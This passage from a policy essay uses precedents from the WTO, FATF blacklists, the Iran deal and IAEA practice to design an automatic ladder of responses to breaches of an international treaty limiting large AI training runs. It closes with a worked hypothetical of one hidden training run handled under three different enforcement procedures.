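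WTO members still use the rest of the dispute system, and have brought 55 new cases since the appeals body stopped working, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). In 2020 a group that includes China, Brazil and the European Union set up a substitute appeals process and promised not to block rulings in disputes with each other by appealing to the defunct body. The group has 61 members and has resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The United States has not joined. In late October Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) rated the chances of agreement on a wider repair as poor.

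### Blacklists for banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons. Its staff and members evaluate countries, and its plenary meeting of member states decides which to put on two public lists. Banks and regulators then act on the lists under national law.

The FATF plenary last changed the lists on 30 October 2026. It removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco from the grey list and added no one, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). FATF had listed 22 jurisdictions in June, in *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), so 18 remain.

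| List | Places on it | What FATF asks of its members |
|---|---|---|
| Black list, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Refuse their banks branches and new correspondent accounts, and limit business with them |
| Black list, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Check transactions more closely, in proportion to the risk |
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Take the listing into account when judging risk |

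Banks hold correspondent accounts with each other to move money across borders, so a country whose banks have none is largely cut off from international payments. The countermeasures in the table come from an Indonesian report, HeadTopics' *FATF Perbarui Daftar Yurisdiksi Berisiko Tinggi Tanpa Perubahan* (2026).

FATF gives better notice than the Security Council gave Iraq. According to FATF's *grey list* (2026), a country on the list has agreed to fix named weaknesses by set dates. It can get off the list by doing so. FATF has warned Myanmar that it will consider countermeasures unless it makes further progress by February 2027, and Vietnam that it will consider "next steps" after that. But the lists work best on countries that want to stay connected to the world's banks. Iran still hasn't carried out most of the plan it accepted in 2016.

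Critics can fairly ask whether the lists punish weak capacity more than bad faith. Giles Thomson, FATF's president, said assessors had rated 84 per cent of the outcomes they examined in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Most of the places on the grey list are poor or at war. No G20 member is on either list, though Turkey and South Africa were on the grey list in recent years. In October FATF agreed to tailor its assessments to countries with little administrative capacity, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). It also adopted an evaluation of the United States, due out in December, which will let outsiders see how it judges its most powerful member.

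Banks may also go further than FATF requires. FATF doesn't ask them to treat every customer with a link to a grey-listed country as suspicious, and it has asked that the extra checks on Myanmar not disrupt humanitarian aid or the money migrants send home. But nobody reviews a bank's decision to drop a customer because the paperwork has become too expensive. An AI inspectorate's list could similarly lead cloud companies to refuse every customer from a listed country.

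### What an AI agreement could borrow

The drafters of an AI agreement could write a ladder of responses into the treaty, so that each kind of breach had a known consequence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* already sorts training runs by size. Its drafters would leave those below 10²² operations alone, require approval and monitoring up to 10²⁴, and prohibit anything larger. A ladder might use the same lines:

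| Breach | What every party would have to do |
|---|---|
| Late or incomplete declaration | Support extra inspections, at the offender's expense |
| Unapproved run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Sell the offender no new chips until inspectors have checked the site |
| Refusal to admit inspectors | Stop chip sales and cloud services, and make the offender's exporters post bonds |
| Run above 10²⁴ operations | Impose sanctions that increase every month until the run stops |
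| Large run that continues under sanctions | Nothing automatic, but parties may ask a tribunal for permission to disrupt it |

The idea of requiring bonds comes from the American banana measures of March 1999. Exporters would get their money back if inspectors later cleared the site, so a mistaken accusation would do less lasting damage than it would under a tariff. In 1999 the Europeans objected that the United States had acted before it had permission, and a treaty could grant that permission in advance.

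A ladder helps give notice, keep responses proportionate and treat like cases alike, but a careful violator can stay just below each step, much as Iran exceeded the nuclear deal's limits one at a time. The steps would also go out of date, because a training run of 10²⁴ operations will produce a more capable model in three years than it does now. The parties would have to keep lowering the thresholds.

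To stop one government from blocking the ladder of responses, the treaty could start each response on a set date unless a large majority voted to stop it, with the accused state excluded from the vote. Snapback in the Iran deal also restored sanctions by default unless a vote prevented it. Unlike snapback, an AI treaty could require a finding from the inspectorate first, which would avoid a dispute over which governments were entitled to start the process. States could still regain a veto by leaving a tribunal's seats empty, as the United States did at the WTO. To prevent this, the treaty could keep tribunal members in office until their successors arrived.

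Deadlines help only if the treaty also states what happens when they pass. The banana arbitrators had 60 days, until 2 March 1999. They issued a first decision that day and the final one on 9 April, explaining that the time limit governed how they worked and did not end their authority. Under snapback, by contrast, the old sanctions returned on the thirtieth day if the Council did nothing. An AI treaty could say that a finding stands if an appeal isn't over in time, or that a site counts as closed to inspectors if they haven't entered it within five days. Deadlines would also bind the inspectors, which would answer governments that suspect them of delay.

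A cap set by arbitrators would be harder to transfer, because a hidden training run doesn't cause any particular country a measurable loss of sales. The arbitrators might use the price of the computing instead. A six-month run on 40,000 H100s would take about 173 million chip-hours, worth roughly $350 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A penalty of that size wouldn't deter a government that expected the finished model to be worth billions. If a violator expects a 60% chance of facing the penalty, the penalty has to exceed its gain by two-thirds to deter it. A useful cap would therefore be several times the cost of the run. Its main purpose would be to stop a strong state from using a small breach as an excuse for a trade war it wanted anyway.

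The parties could also promise not to sabotage projects that inspectors had certified, a promise that MAIM lacks. A government that still had doubts would have to ask for another inspection before it did anything else. But inspectors can make mistakes, and a certificate could protect a violator. In 30 days, 40,000 H100s could perform about 50 times the computation that the draft agreement allows, so certificates would have to expire within days or depend on continuous monitoring. The promise would also be hard to enforce, since covert sabotage may look like an ordinary fault. A government that feared extinction would probably break the promise.

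### Would governments still vote for findings?

The main objection to automatic penalties is that they would make governments reluctant to find anyone in breach. Voting for a finding is easy when sanctions can be argued about next year, but harder when the vote would halt chip exports in ten days and the country's own chip companies would lobby against it. The IAEA's record gives the objection some support. In June 2025 its Board found Iran in non-compliance but held back the referral to the UN Security Council, and even then 11 members abstained. The Board had a good diplomatic reason to wait, but a few of the 19 members who voted in favour would probably have hesitated if sanctions had followed at once.

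Automatic penalties can remain the stronger deterrent despite some of this reluctance to issue findings. Suppose that without them, 80 per cent of real breaches lead to a finding and states act on half of the findings. A violator then faces a 40 per cent chance of a response. If penalties were automatic and states carried them out nine times in ten, the risk would be about the same with only 45 per cent of breaches leading to a finding. The reluctance would have to cut findings nearly in half before the automatic system became the weaker deterrent.

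Drafters can also let findings take effect without a vote to approve them. At the WTO, a panel's ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so no diplomat has to condemn anyone. An AI inspectorate's findings could likewise take effect unless, say, two-thirds of the parties objected. States would also be less afraid to accept a finding if the first responses to it were mild and reversible.

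The pressure would then move to the inspectors. A director general who knew that one sentence would stop a country's chip imports might soften it, and governments would fight harder over who became director general. After the United States lost the ability to block WTO rulings, it blocked the appointment of judges. It may therefore be wiser to make only the lower steps automatic and leave sanctions that could wreck an economy to a vote in which governments have to give reasons.

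### One hidden run under three procedures

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of procedure matters. A state secretly starts a training run on 40,000 H100s, expected to last 180 days and use about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The run passes the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ within 14 hours. The site draws around 40 megawatts, enough for satellites to spot, and on day 45 the inspectorate notices it and asks for an explanation. The state refuses to let inspectors in. The inspectorate gathers power records and a whistleblower's account, and by day 75 it has enough evidence for a finding.

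If states are free to respond as they like, one could bomb the site on day 46. Under the earlier assumptions about false alarms, a single flag means a 31 per cent chance of a violation, so the bombed data centre would probably be compliant. The inspected state's allies might do nothing, even after the finding. In 2003 the attack on Iraq came 112 days after inspections resumed, on a date the attackers had chosen before the inspectors had learned much.

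If a board has to refer the case to the Security Council, Iran's case gives a rough timetable. In 2005–06 the IAEA Board took 133 days to go from finding to referral. At that pace the Council would receive the case on day 208, four weeks after the run had ended, and at the pace of 2025–26 it would receive it on day 529. The Council can move much faster when no permanent member objects, as when it imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990. But an AI violator with an ally among the permanent members could count on delay or a veto.

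Under the automatic ladder, the state has until day 50 to explain itself and until day 55 to admit inspectors. When it refuses, other parties stop selling it chips and cloud services, and its exporters post bonds. Sanctions follow on day 85, ten days after the finding, unless a large majority votes to stop them. On day 115 any party can ask the tribunal for permission to disrupt the run.

| Procedure | When the response begins | Days left in the run |
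|---|---|---|
| Each state decides for itself | Any time from day 46, or never | 134 at most |
| Referral at the pace of 2005–06 | After day 208 | None |
| Referral at the pace of 2025–26 | After day 529 | None |
| Automatic ladder | Day 55 | 125 |

The responses on the ladder would come before the run ends, but they may not stop it. The state already has its chips, so the export ban doesn't slow the run, and the state may decide to endure the sanctions until the run finishes on day 180. Whether it does depends on what it expects to gain and lose. Even if it stopped on day 85, the run would be 47 per cent complete, and because models improve slowly as computation grows, the partly trained model might not be much weaker than the finished one.

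The tribunal would also have to work quickly. The banana arbitration took 70 days from referral to decision. At that speed, a request made on day 115 would get a decision on day 185, five days after the run ended. With a ten-day limit, the decision would come by day 125, with 55 days of the run left.

The result also depends on the size of the cluster. With 200,000 H100s, the state would finish the same run in 36 days, nine days before the inspectorate noticed the site, so no procedure could interrupt it. Other states could only impose the penalties afterwards, on a government that already had the model and could have copied it anywhere.
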